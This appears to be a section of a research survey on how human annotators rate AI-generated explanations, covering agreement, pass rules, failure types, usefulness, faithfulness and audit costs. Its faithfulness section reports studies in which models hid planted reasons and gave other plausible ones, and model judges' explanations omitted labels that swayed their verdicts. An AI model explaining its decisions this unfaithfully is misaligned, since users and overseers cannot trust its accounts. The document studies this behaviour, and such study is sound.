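Researchers can raise an agreement figure by changing which annotators they include. Suppose Anna and Ben agree on 90% of explanations, and each agrees with Carla on 70%. Average pairwise agreement is 77%. If the researchers remove Carla, it rises to 90%, but they still don't know whether she was careless or the only one who read the whole file.

Wiegreffe and colleagues removed some workers in this way. They had also tried three or four versions of the questions and the screen, changing them until agreement was as high as they could make it. Better wording can reduce real misunderstandings. Removing people because they disagree is riskier, since the final alpha then partly measures how well the researchers selected workers who agree.

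In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), the researchers hired new annotators to redo the ratings if alpha fell below 0.3. A published alpha above 0.3 then partly reflects this rule, because some batches would reach 0.3 on the second attempt by luck alone. Readers can't tell how many attempts a batch needed unless the paper says so.

The inflation may be small. After their main study of acceptability, Wiegreffe and colleagues had workers who had done none of the earlier tasks rate the entailment explanations in the test set again. Alpha was 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the original group. However, both groups probably faced the same exams and checks, so the result doesn't show how people who hadn't been selected this way would have rated the explanations.

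Removing annotators is safer when their mistakes don't depend on taste. *Play Favorites* mixed in responses that the researchers had altered to deserve a low score on a particular quality. It removed annotators who repeatedly failed to notice and had others redo their work. A more experienced team also rated 210 of the responses, and the regular annotators matched their ratings 91% of the time on average. In an audit of expense claims, an annotator who accepts a test explanation that overlooks an approval has made a mistake, regardless of how complete anyone thinks an explanation should be.

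### Is disagreement error or real variation?

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement as noise. They assume that an explanation either supports the decision or doesn't, that annotators sometimes get it wrong, and that a majority vote removes most of their mistakes. If each of three annotators is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Saha and colleagues used majority votes in this way.

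A growing body of work treats much of the disagreement between annotators as information. Chen and colleagues call it "human label variation" and argue that it often reflects different interpretations. If half of all competent readers would find an explanation inadequate, the majority judgment of three readers depends on which three are chosen, and recording only that judgment would hide how evenly readers are divided.

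The high figures for clearly defined tasks support the first view. People can agree very well when they have precise rules and the relevant documents, which suggests that some of the disagreement elsewhere comes from vague instructions. Annotators also sometimes use different labels for the same opinion. In one of Wadhwa and colleagues' examples, several workers noticed that an answer left out the possibility that Sherpas might not return, but some called the omission major and others called it minor, so a majority vote would only settle a difference in wording.

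But the same study also provides evidence of real variation. The workers had to write a reason for every rating, and the quality of these reasons convinced Wadhwa and colleagues that the workers were paying attention. The researchers therefore read the kappa of 0.33 as a sign of "genuine subjectivity".

They then tried to remove the differences in vocabulary. They used a language model to convert each of the two middle ratings, together with the worker's written reason, into a score from 0 to 100, following a common scoring guide. This brought the scores closer to those that experts gave with the same guide, but it had little effect on how well workers agreed with one another. The conversion had little chance of changing overall agreement, because the ratings left alone, "complete" and "missing everything", made up 85% of the total. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that most of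 the workers' disagreements were about substance.

Chen and colleagues' work, described earlier, shows that annotators' differences can persist. A classifier identified the annotator much more reliably from 50 labels and explanations than from one, whereas random slips would have cancelled out over many examples. This is good evidence that not all variation is random, but a persistent habit isn't necessarily legitimate. An annotator who never opens the second page of the file will consistently make the same kind of mistake, and three annotators with that habit will outvote one who does open it.

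Another result from Wiegreffe and colleagues fits either view. They trained a model to pick the best of five explanations, once using the majority judgement of three workers and once using that of one randomly chosen worker. With majority labels, the model picked an explanation that all three workers had accepted for 59.9% of the commonsense questions, compared with 57.4% with single labels. For entailment, the figures were 38.7% and 38.5%. The researchers doubted that such gains were worth three times as many ratings. Majority labels may have helped so little because workers disagreed for good reasons, or because a model trained on thousands of examples averages out random mistakes.

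The pass rate depends on how many workers must accept an explanation. Of the 1,250 commonsense explanations in the worked example above, 32% pass if all three workers must accept them, 58% pass by majority, and 76% pass if one acceptance is enough. If a report gives only the majority figure, readers cannot tell whether the workers nearly always agreed or often split.

Both views are partly right, and an auditor can often find out which applies to a particular case. The annotators first rate the case independently and note their reasons. If they disagree, they see each other's notes. Suppose one annotator fails the sentence about the $200 limit because of the manager's approval on page 4, and the other looks at page 4 and changes their own rating. The second annotator's original rating was an error, and averaging the two ratings would have kept half of that error in the score. Now suppose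 there is no approval on file, and they disagree about whether the explanation should have mentioned that. Both have read everything, and no document will settle the question. The company can write a rule for such cases or report that its annotators disagreed.

The auditor should keep the original ratings as well as those revised after discussion, and calculate agreement from the originals. Annotators may give in to a more confident colleague, and once two of them have talked until they agree, their judgements are no longer independent.

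## How often do explanations pass, and why do they fail?

Published pass rates range from under a third to more than 99%. Models have improved over the years, but much of the range comes from differences in what researchers counted as a pass. Two studies of older models show how much the definition of a pass can change the rate.

### One set of ratings, several pass rates

In *e-ViL*, explanations from the best model, e-UG, scored an average of 68.5 out of 100 across three datasets. The other three models scored between 59.2 and 62.8. Workers also rated human-written explanations, which scored only 79.3.

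The table shows how the human-written explanations would do under two simple pass rules, based on about 3,600 ratings per dataset.

| Human-written explanations | Only "yes" passes | "Yes" and "weak yes" pass | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X (questions about photographs) | 66.3% | 91.4% | 84.5 |
| VCR (questions about film scenes) | 51.3% | 87.9% | 77.3 |
| e-SNLI-VE (statements about photographs) | 55.1% | 82.8% | 76.2 |

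The pass rate depends on whether a weak yes counts as a pass. For VCR, 51% of the ratings are passes if only a yes counts, and 88% are if a weak yes is enough. The choice also changes the order of the datasets, since VCR's explanations do worse than e-SNLI-VE's under the stricter rule but better under the looser one.

Some human-written explanations deserved to lose credit. For part of e-SNLI-VE, crowd workers wrote new explanations while looking at the photographs, and the researchers found flaws in 17 of the 100 they checked. Human explanations are a useful comparison for a model's, but a model that matches them may still explain many decisions badly.

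In the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, the pass rule is the number of workers, out of three, who must accept an explanation. GPT-3 wrote five explanations per question, the first by choosing the most likely next word at every step and the other four by choosing with some randomness. The percentages appear to cover all 1,241 commonsense questions and 1,250 entailment pairs that received these ratings.

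| GPT-3's explanations | All three workers accept | At least two accept |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, first explanation | 46.3% | 77.9% |
| Entailment, first explanation | 31.5% | 51.0% |
| Commonsense, at least one of the five | 79.5% | 97.7% |
| Entailment, at least one of the five | 51.2% | 79.5% |

Nearly a third of the first explanations for commonsense answers pass under the lenient rule but fail under the strict one. GPT-3 did much better on commonsense questions than on entailment under either rule. But if one study had reported the strict result for commonsense (46.3%) and another the lenient result for entailment (51.0%), entailment would have looked easier.

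The last two rows are higher because they give credit if any of the five explanations passes. The four random explanations were individually worse, and all three workers accepted only 25.1% of them for commonsense questions and 11.3% for entailment. A "best of five" figure is relevant only to a system that can pick out the good explanation. An audit of a live system should rate the explanation people received.

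The pass rate also depends on the number of annotators, even when the explanations are the same. Suppose each annotator independently has a 90% chance of accepting a given explanation. Going from three annotators to five lowers the chance that all of them accept it from 73% to 59%, but raises the chance that a majority do from 97% to 99%.

### Recent audits

Three audits published between November 2025 and March 2026 report mostly favourable results, though the models they cover date mainly from 2023 and 2024. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) studied model judges that checked chatbot replies for problems such as harmful advice, personal data or factual errors. Each judge gave a verdict and an explanation of up to 50 words. Pawar and colleagues audited explanations of why a law did or didn't apply to a case. *REFLEX* (Kong,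 Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of adjusting a fact-checking model's internal activity so that its explanations fit its verdicts better.

| Audit | Explanations judged | Who judged | What counted as a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biskupski and Kleber | A subset, number not given | Not stated | "High quality", not defined | GPT-4o and QwQ: up to 98%; Qwen2.5 7B: 80% to 86% |
| Pawar and colleagues | 150 per model | At least two of the researchers | Anything above 0 on a scale from 0 to 2 | GPT-4o mini: 146 of 150; Mistral 7B: 143 of 150 |
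| Kong and colleagues | 30 claims, each explained by several systems | Ten undergraduates | No pass mark, ratings from 1 to 5 | Average soundness from 2.84 to 3.92 |

The gap between the large and small model judges is plausible, but missing details make it hard to tell how reliable it is. If the sample contained 50 explanations per model, 98% would mean that only one failed. "Up to 98%" is also the best result from several versions of the judges' instructions. Biskupski and Kleber included Qwen2.5 7B because they expected a small model to explain its verdicts much worse, and that expectation could have affected the ratings if the reader knew which model wrote each explanation. The few failures of GPT-4o and QwQ occurred because the models interpreted the task differently from the person who labelled the data. The researchers say that these explanations were not necessarily incorrect, so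 some might have passed if the task had been worded more clearly.

In the audit of legal explanations, a 2 meant satisfactory, clear and specific to the case, a 1 meant acceptable despite some problem, and a 0 meant incorrect, unclear or otherwise unacceptable. Pawar and colleagues averaged two people's ratings, and an explanation apparently needed a 0 from both to count as unacceptable. The pass rates of 95% and 97%, which reflect 7 and 4 unacceptable explanations, are therefore based on a lenient rule. Mistral 7B's explanations of why a law applied averaged 1.75, so if only a 2 counted as a pass, between 75% and 87.5% of their ratings would pass, depending on how many of the others were 0s. The sample size is also unclear. The paper describes 150 explanations per model for each of two datasets, which would make 600, but it gives a total of 300 and counts the unacceptable ones out of 150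 per model.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers rated explanations only for correct predictions. Fewer than half of the laws that the two models picked as relevant were right (43% to 49%, depending on the model and dataset), and a lawyer using such a system would see explanations for the wrong ones too. Pawar and colleagues hope that users will discard wrong predictions when the explanations make no sense. Testing this would require showing people the explanations of wrong predictions, which may well be as fluent as the others.

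Kong and colleagues included explanations of wrong verdicts in their evaluation. Of their four ratings, the closest to a justification rating is soundness, meaning whether an explanation seems valid and logical. Students gave the paper's own system an average of 3.92 for soundness, and gave ChatGPT 2.84 when it had only the claim. When ChatGPT was given the correct verdict to explain, it still averaged only 3.89, short of top marks. A separate rating, misleadingness, measured whether the explanation fitted the true verdict, so a well-argued explanation of a wrong verdict would do badly on it. The averages don't show how many explanations failed, because 3.9 could come from 30 decent explanations or from 22 excellent ones and 8 terrible ones. The students' scores are still more informative than the paper's larger evaluation, which used ChatGPT as the judge, because ChatGPT rated soundness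 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than the students did on the same 30 claims.

### Five ways to fail

In one example from *e-ViL*, the models had to explain why a photograph contradicts the statement that the people are flying kites at the beach. The human-written explanation was that a construction site is different from the beach. The best model, e-UG, generated "People cannot be flying kites while they are standing on a street." This is clumsy, since people can fly kites on a street, but it mentions the relevant fact, that they are on a street rather than at the beach. Another model's explanation was that people can't walk and fly kites at the same time, which has nothing to do with the beach. A third model generated that they "cannot be flying and flying at the same time", which gives no reason.

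Insufficient support was the most common problem in that study. Workers ticked it for 23% to 26% of explanations, depending on the model. It was about twice as common for the film scenes in VCR (31.2%) as for the simpler questions in VQA-X (15.4%). These figures include explanations that workers accepted with a weak yes, so they aren't failure rates. In a more recent example from Kong and colleagues, the claim was that 24 of every 100 children in US schools speak Spanish, and the evidence included the share of pupils who were learning English, about 10%. The model's explanation was that the number of Spanish speakers was below 24 in 100, "so the claim is refuted". But the 10% figure leaves out the many Spanish-speaking children who are fluent in English, so the correct verdict was that there wasn't enough evidence.

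False claims about the input are easier to prove. In *e-ViL*, workers found that 15.9% of e-UG's explanations misdescribed the image, compared with 20.4% to 25.0% for the other models. The researchers designed e-UG to make better use of the image, and this seems to have worked. But it was no better than the others at justifying its answers sufficiently (25.0%). Describing the image accurately and building an argument from it are separate skills, so an auditor should count the two kinds of failure separately.

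An explanation can also make a false claim about the rules. In one case about the redemption of bonds, a model correctly said that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on fair trials, did not apply. But it gave as its reason that the matter was civil and not criminal, and the article explicitly covers civil rights and obligations. In another case, the model got the facts wrong and identified four of the victim's relatives as the attackers in an assault. Pawar and colleagues gave both explanations a 0.

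Restatements are also common. Asked to explain why a person's bladder is empty immediately after peeing, GPT-3 wrote, "After peeing, the bladder is empty." On both of Wiegreffe and colleagues' tasks, raters found no new information in GPT-3's explanations about 45% of the time, compared with about 40% for the human-written entailment explanations and 20% for ECQA. Some facts, like this one, would be hard for most people to explain more deeply, and an auditor may prefer to leave such cases out of the sample.

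Vague explanations give a reason that would fit many other cases equally well. One model explained that Article 3 of the Convention applied because the events were a special case of the torture and degrading treatment that it prohibits. That would be true of any successful complaint under Article 3, and it doesn't mention what happened to this applicant, so nobody can check it against the file. Pawar and colleagues gave it a 1 and describe such paraphrases of the law as a common problem. They don't publish a count, but given the average scores, at most 12% to 25% of ratings for explanations of why a law applied could be 1s, depending on the model and dataset. Biskupski and Kleber also found that Qwen2.5 7B's explanations were often too general.

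Some explanations contradict the decision. A user asked a chatbot how to steal art from museums, and it replied that this was illegal and advised against it. Qwen2.5 7B correctly judged that the reply did not promote illegal activity. Its explanation started well but then included the claim that the reply "does not completely avoid providing information" on how to identify valuable items. The reply contained no such information, and including it would have supported the opposite verdict.

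When an explanation sounds right, it can be hard to notice that it supports a different decision. One of Kong and colleagues' models rejected a claim that a health plan covered pre-existing conditions. It explained that the plan didn't cover them, but then added that the plan "only covers pre-existing conditions that existed before the plan was purchased". All pre-existing conditions existed before then, so the second statement supports the claim. GPT-3 had to explain why a picture caption about an officer standing near a large structure contradicts the statement that an officer is enjoying coffee in a shop. It wrote that the first officer was "not necessarily" the second, which is a reason to label the pair "neutral" rather than a contradiction.

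Outright contradictions seem rare, judging by the 1.8% that readers flagged in Mikhailov and colleagues' study. They still deserve a closer look, because the explanation may be right and the decision wrong.

The five types overlap. The objection about the museum reply is both false and contradictory, and a vague enough explanation is hard to tell from a restatement. If annotators can tick several problems for the same explanation, as in *e-ViL*, the percentages don't add up to a failure rate.

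### Why the rates don't share a scale

Nobody can tell how much of the increase from about 69% in 2021 to 98% in 2026 is due to better explanations. The first figure is an average score, in which a weak yes counts as two thirds, and the second is the share of explanations that met an undefined standard. The tasks, annotators and models also differ.

Pass rates are especially high when the criteria are narrow. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) used a model to write reasons for recommending hotels and instant coffee. GPT-5.2 checked whether a verified fact, such as a hotel's certification, supported the sustainability claims, and it passed 99.2% of the explanations. This is good evidence that the model seldom invented environmental benefits, but an explanation could pass without giving anyone an adequate reason to choose the recommended hotel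 or coffee.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, used another undemanding criterion, whether an explanation was misleading, for example because it argued for a wrong answer. Three raters read GPT-4's answers to 200 varied instructions, and at least two of the three found an explanation in 137 of them. No more than one rater called any of these explanations misleading, so all 137 could be said to pass, but an explanation can meet this criterion without giving a useful reason. Only about ten of the explanations concerned classification, the kind of decision that most of the other studies cover.

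Other evaluations compare explanations with a reference text. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models searched computer logs for signs of cyberattacks and explained what they found. A model judge scored the explanations from 1 to 5 by how well they matched a description of the real attack, and average scores ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 across tasks. Two of the researchers also rated 30 examples, and their scores were 0.2 points higher than the judge's on average. The scores cover only attacks that the models correctly detected and leave out false alarms, which an analyst would also have to read about.

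The same explanations can do well on one criterion and badly on another. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) covers 20 models that explained why a request had been denied, in cases with several grounds for denial. Three model judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for having correct reasons. The ratings poorly predicted whether a person who fixed exactly the problems named would then get the request approved. An explanation that passed this second test was rated higher than one that failed it only 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half, when guessing would give 50%. For example, if a hotel claim is over the limit and also lacks a receipt, an explanation that mentions only the limit is correct, but an employee who gets a manager's approval and resubmits the claim will be refused again.

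Different studies would also give different results for the explanation "This claim breaches company policy" when a bill is over the limit and has no approval on file. The explanation is true and doesn't argue for a wrong decision, so Kunz and Kuhlmann's raters would have little reason to call it misleading. A check like the one for hotels and coffee would pass it, because the file supports the whole explanation. Pawar and colleagues might give it a 1 for being generic, and so not count it as unacceptable. It would fail under the rule against restatements in *e-ViL*.

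## Does a high rating mean that the explanation is useful or faithful?

High ratings don't show that a system's explanations help people make better decisions or reveal how the system made its own, because the annotators tested neither. An explanation's usefulness depends on what people do after reading it, and its faithfulness depends on whether it matches what happened inside the system.

### Do better-rated explanations help more?

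Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, compared ratings of explanations with how much the explanations helped a classifier, a program that picks an answer. They trained two versions of a small language model, GPT-2, to explain why an answer option for a commonsense question was right or wrong. One version only wrote explanations, and the other also learned to predict whether the option was right. Three of the researchers rated a sample of 200 explanations from each version and 200 written by people. For each source, the researchers trained a classifier to choose among five options using that source's explanations.

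| Source of explanations | Rated as supporting the label | Rated as valid reasoning | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8% |
| Model that only explained | 51.3% | 28.5% | 46.0% |
| Model that also predicted | 32.0% | 10.7% | 46.8% |
| People | 68.2% | 49.0% | 94.5% |

Raters judged the first model's explanations valid more than twice as often as the second's, but the classifiers did about equally well with both. Kunz and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the claims the second model made up sometimes contained useful hints. One question asked how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts that he knew were fake, and the models had to explain the answer option "painful memories". The first model reasonably wrote that painful memories are not a feeling. The second wrote that a person who fears being embarrassed is called a bad person. This is nonsense, but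 the word "embarrassed" might steer a classifier towards a better option.

The human-written explanations greatly improved the classifier's accuracy, although raters judged only about half of them valid. Some only stated that a wrong option was not correct, which gives no reason but does give a classifier enough information to pick the right answer. On the entailment task, raters judged about two thirds of both models' explanations valid, but accuracy was lower with them (about 86.5%) than without explanations (89.8%).

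These classifiers were trained on many explanations from the same source and could learn which kinds to ignore. Someone who receives a single decision can't do that, so the results may not carry over to people.

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had crowd workers answer a question, read an explanation by one of three language models, and answer again. Five workers answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

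| Category | First answer | Second answer | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Wrong | Right | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful | Right or wrong | Wrong | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Unsure | Right | Right | 47.2% | 29.9% |

The share of useful explanations looks very low partly because workers already knew many of the answers, which left the explanations nothing to correct. Excluding the "unsure" cases, 34% of explanations were useful on StrategyQA and 22% on OBQA. The "not useful" category also combines explanations that failed to help with ones that led workers to abandon a right answer.

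For StrategyQA, Joshi and colleagues also had people judge eight properties of each explanation. One was whether it supported the model's answer, which is close to a justification rating. This property was not important for usefulness, since an explanation can mislead the reader by supporting a wrong answer. No single property or pair of properties predicted usefulness well.

One of the paper's examples of a useful explanation concerns whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The explanation dates the start of the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. The movement flourished in the 1920s, so an annotator who checked the facts should fail the explanation. But it led workers from the wrong answer to the right one, because with either date, Capone lived late enough to have read the works. For the question of whether gorillas fight with pandas, the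 explanation was that gorillas are native to Africa and pandas to China. That is true and supports the answer "no", but workers had already answered correctly without it.

### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

Organisations often want explanations so that staff can catch a system's mistakes. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help with this. They gave 100 students ten difficult visual puzzles, each a grid with a missing panel to choose. One group of 20 worked alone. The other groups saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the AI's probability for each option. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles.

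Students rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one in 16.2% of cases with the written explanation and 37.5% with the probabilities. Each group had 20 students who each faced four wrong answers, so these are 13 and 30 cases out of 80.

The first version of the paper reported that the differences between conditions were highly significant (*p* < 0.001). However, it gave an identical test result for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error. The revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports *p* = 0.055 for the differences between conditions, slightly above the usual threshold, and no longer calls them significant. The 21-point gap may well be real, but with such small groups it could also be due to chance. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the format may not be the only cause.

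These figures also don't show how many mistakes students noticed. Students who worked alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. Many who distrusted the AI's answer would therefore have replaced it with another wrong one, and the researchers would have counted this as a failure.

In a second experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the order found in the first experiment reversed. Students corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a written explanation, 35.0% when they saw probabilities and 27.5% when they saw only the answer. Their overall accuracy was 72.5% with explanations, 47.0% with probabilities and 48.5% with the answer alone. The revised paper offers several possible reasons, including that readers can compare a written explanation with a written argument more easily than with a pattern of shapes. The LSAT model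 also often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which made the probabilities a poor warning of mistakes. Since the tasks, models and explanations all differed, the experiments can't show which reason mattered most.

In the first version, average ratings mostly matched performance, although it concluded that ratings of trust, confidence and clarity are poor predictors of performance. Students rated the probabilities clearer than the written explanations on the puzzles (4.42 out of 5 versus 3.50), and the written explanations clearer on the logic questions (4.40 versus 3.74). In both cases, they did better with the format they rated clearer. These aren't justification ratings, but they don't support the claim that ratings never match usefulness.

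In a smaller experiment in the same paper, explanations did raise students' confidence without improving their accuracy. The 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing a heatmap or written explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence barely changed after they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

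Trust can also be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, had 205 people read explanations of right and wrong answers to exam-style questions, rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 7, and give the main basis for the rating. Participants based about 65% of their ratings mainly on the explanation, and the average trust in those ratings was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76.

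Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on explanations can't detect wrong answers. But the experiment measured trust and didn't ask people to find mistakes. Someone who noticed a mistake would probably have said they relied on their own knowledge, which would leave mainly people who noticed nothing in the group that said they relied on the explanations. The researchers had also removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy before the experiment, so the rest were probably more persuasive than usual.

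The results by difficulty don't depend on what people said they based their trust on. On easy questions, average trust was much lower for wrong answers than for right ones (3.69 versus 4.98). On hard questions, it was slightly higher for wrong answers (4.72 versus 4.52). People seem to be worst at telling right answers from wrong ones on hard questions, where they most need help.

Explanations can still help people who lack knowledge. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, described earlier, participants who couldn't solve a problem judged the AI's answer more accurately when they also saw its reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or arguments for and against the answer. Participants who already knew how to solve the problem did best with only the answer. The same explanation can therefore help one reader and distract another, even if annotators give it a single rating.

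Explanations can also take attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants broadly welcomed explanations of an AI's advice, and four linked them to greater trust and willingness to follow it. But the explanations didn't significantly change how often participants accepted the advice or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to decide on. The researchers infer that reading the explanations replaced checking the plan, although eye movements can't prove that.

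### Why annotators can't see what caused a decision

Two expense checkers could give the same explanation for rejecting the same hotel bill, even though one rejected it because of the policy and the other, as in the earlier example, because the invoice is in a foreign language. An annotator who sees only the file, the decision and the explanation has to give both explanations the same rating. Hiring more annotators or training them better would not change that.

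A low rating doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either, because the system may have acted on the mistake the annotator found. To find out what caused a decision, someone has to look inside the system or change something and see whether the decision changes.

Researchers can make this easier by planting a cause themselves. Hao and colleagues inserted into a model's reasoning either an extreme or a plausible reason for leaving an obvious name off a list. The extreme reasons expressed hatred of humans, while the plausible ones were milder, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The researchers tested three models on 50 requests for lists, 100 times each per condition, and then asked the models why the name was missing.

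| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the name, nothing planted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the name, extreme reason planted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the name, plausible reason planted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Replies that disclosed the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Replies that disclosed the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

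The planted reasons clearly changed the lists, but the models usually gave other reasons when asked. For example, their stated reason for leaving out Einstein was to include a wider range of fields. That is a sensible reason, and an annotator who saw only the request, the list and the reply might well accept it. The study didn't include such ratings.

The disclosure rates are probably somewhat too low. A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. The paper also describes asking the question after all 30,000 responses with a planted reason, although some of those lists still included the name. If that description is accurate, DeepSeek-R1 had nothing to disclose in 43.6% of the cases with a plausible reason, and its disclosure rate among the lists that did change could be as high as 63%. This barely affects the low rates for extreme reasons.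 The results come only from requests for lists in an artificial situation, so they don't show how often ordinary explanations omit a cause.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied model judges that compared two summaries of a document and explained their verdicts. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither should have been clearly better. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. They hid, showed or swapped the labels, or replaced them with meaningless badges.

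The judges' verdicts changed in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, when correct labels replaced swapped ones. The summaries stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the labels affected the verdicts. If a judge's explanation cites the winning summary's accuracy but doesn't mention the label, it leaves out part of the cause. An annotator can't detect this omission by comparing the explanation with the two summaries.

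Tapwal and colleagues also found that the judges' explanations changed substantially when the labels were changed, even if the verdict stayed the same. They regard this as a sign of rationalisation, meaning that the judges fit their reasons to the labels. This evidence is weaker because almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's wording, and the researchers compared the texts automatically without having people check whether the reasons had changed too. The study also covers only five small models and gives no confidence intervals.

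The judges' verdicts were much more stable when they had to write notes with quotations first and then score the summaries from those notes alone. They changed their verdicts in 5% to 22% of cases after seeing the correct labels. But with the labels hidden, this method produced ties in 82% to 94% of cases, while the ordinary method produced almost none. Ties are reasonable for two paraphrases and probably account for much of the stability. A stable verdict also doesn't prove that the notes caused it.

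### Can people use an explanation without knowing whether it is faithful?

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, instead of as accounts of how the model reached its decision. For example, a model could show a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. The doctor can check a test result against the patient's record, and the result counts for or against a diagnosis regardless of why the model mentioned it. Justification ratings suit this use well because raters also judge whether the reasons hold up against the evidence.

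However, Herrewijnen and colleagues also write in the same paper that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They want explanations to be actionable as well as faithful, meaning that they also help people make informed decisions and take suitable steps. This is their opinion, and they report no experiment.

Whether it matters that the model used the argument it gives depends on what the person relies on. A doctor who confirms a test result cited in an explanation relies on the result itself, whether or not the model used it. An employee who reads that a claim failed because it lacked a manager's approval, and then gets that approval, relies on the explanation being true of the system. If the system actually rejects all foreign invoices, it will reject the claim again.

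Even the doctor could be misled. A model might suggest a diagnosis for a reason it doesn't give and then present only evidence that supports the diagnosis. This selection would be misleading even if every item were accurate. A doctor who knows the whole record could notice the omissions, but one who relies on the model to find the relevant evidence might not.

A justification rating is enough when someone only needs to know whether a text gives good reasons for a decision. A company can use ratings to check whether its rejection letters give adequate reasons, and an editor can use them to check whether a fact-check supports its verdict. Ratings can also help a developer choose between two ways of writing explanations for the same decisions. In each case, a reader can judge the reasons against the evidence without knowing how the system works.

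Other purposes require further tests:

| What someone wants to know | A suitable test |
|---|---|
| Do explanations help staff catch wrong decisions? | Have staff review cases with known mistakes, some with explanations and some without. Count the mistakes they catch and the correct decisions they overturn. |
| Will a claim pass if the employee fixes the problem named in the explanation? | Fix only that problem and run the claim again. |
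| Does the system use something it shouldn't, such as the language of an invoice? | Translate the invoice, keep everything else the same and compare the decisions. |

The last two tests need repeating. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, and that even removing a comma can change the result. An auditor should therefore run the original claim several times and try changes that shouldn't matter. If removing a comma reverses the rejection as often as adding the manager's approval does, the test hasn't shown that the missing approval was the reason.

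## What does an audit cost, and why is it hard to run routinely?

The basic cost of an explanation audit is the number of explanations, times the annotators per explanation, times the minutes per rating, times the wage per minute. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, calculated this cost for explanations of why an image does or doesn't convey a message persuasively. They assumed three annotators, one minute each and a wage of $12 an hour, or $0.20 a minute. That comes to $0.60 per explanation, or $180 for a sample of 300.

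One minute is realistic for short texts. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took 56 to 57 seconds on average to judge chatbot replies, not counting pauses of more than 30 seconds. When they also talked through their reasons afterwards, the total rose to about six minutes per item. At six minutes each, three annotators paid $12 an hour cost $3.60 per explanation. Short written notes would probably take less time, but an auditor who wants to know why annotators disagree has to pay them to give reasons as well as judgments.

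The $0.60 also leaves out recruiting annotators, testing and training them, and settling their disagreements. Suppose 20 people take a qualifying exam for the audit of 300 explanations. Paying each person $2.25, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did, adds $45. Their workers split two to one on 44% of GPT-3's commonsense explanations. If the same happens here, a supervisor has to review 133 explanations. At five minutes each and an assumed $60 an hour, this takes about 11 hours and costs $665. With the ratings included, the total is $890, almost five times the price of the ratings alone.

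The supervisor's 11 hours for 15 hours of rating are fairly close to what a real project needed. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models understand what people mean in context, also had 300 items, three annotators per item and about one minute per rating. The annotators needed roughly 15 hours in total, and settling their disagreements took another 8.

### What researchers have paid

Several studies from earlier sections report their costs. The last column of the table gives the cost of all the ratings for one item, excluding exams and supervision.

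| Study | What an annotator did for one payment | Payment | Annotators | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e-ViL* | Answered a question, then rated a generated and a human-written explanation | $0.12 to $0.13 | 3 | $0.36 to $0.39 |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues, detailed form | Gave up to six ratings of one explanation | $0.25 | 3 | $0.75 |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues, short form | Accepted or rejected each of five explanations | $0.20 | 3 | $0.12 |
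| Palta and colleagues | Rated how plausible an answer was after reading one or two arguments | About $0.33 | 5 | About $1.67 |

For *e-ViL*, evaluating one model on one dataset cost $108 to $117. The payment in the table is that amount divided by 900, because three workers answered each of 300 questions. Evaluating all four models on all three datasets would have cost about $1,300 to $1,400. The full evaluation should have produced 21,600 ratings, but only 19,194 remained, presumably because the filter for wrong answers removed the rest. If the researchers also paid for the removed ratings, each remaining rating cost about an eighth more than the table suggests.

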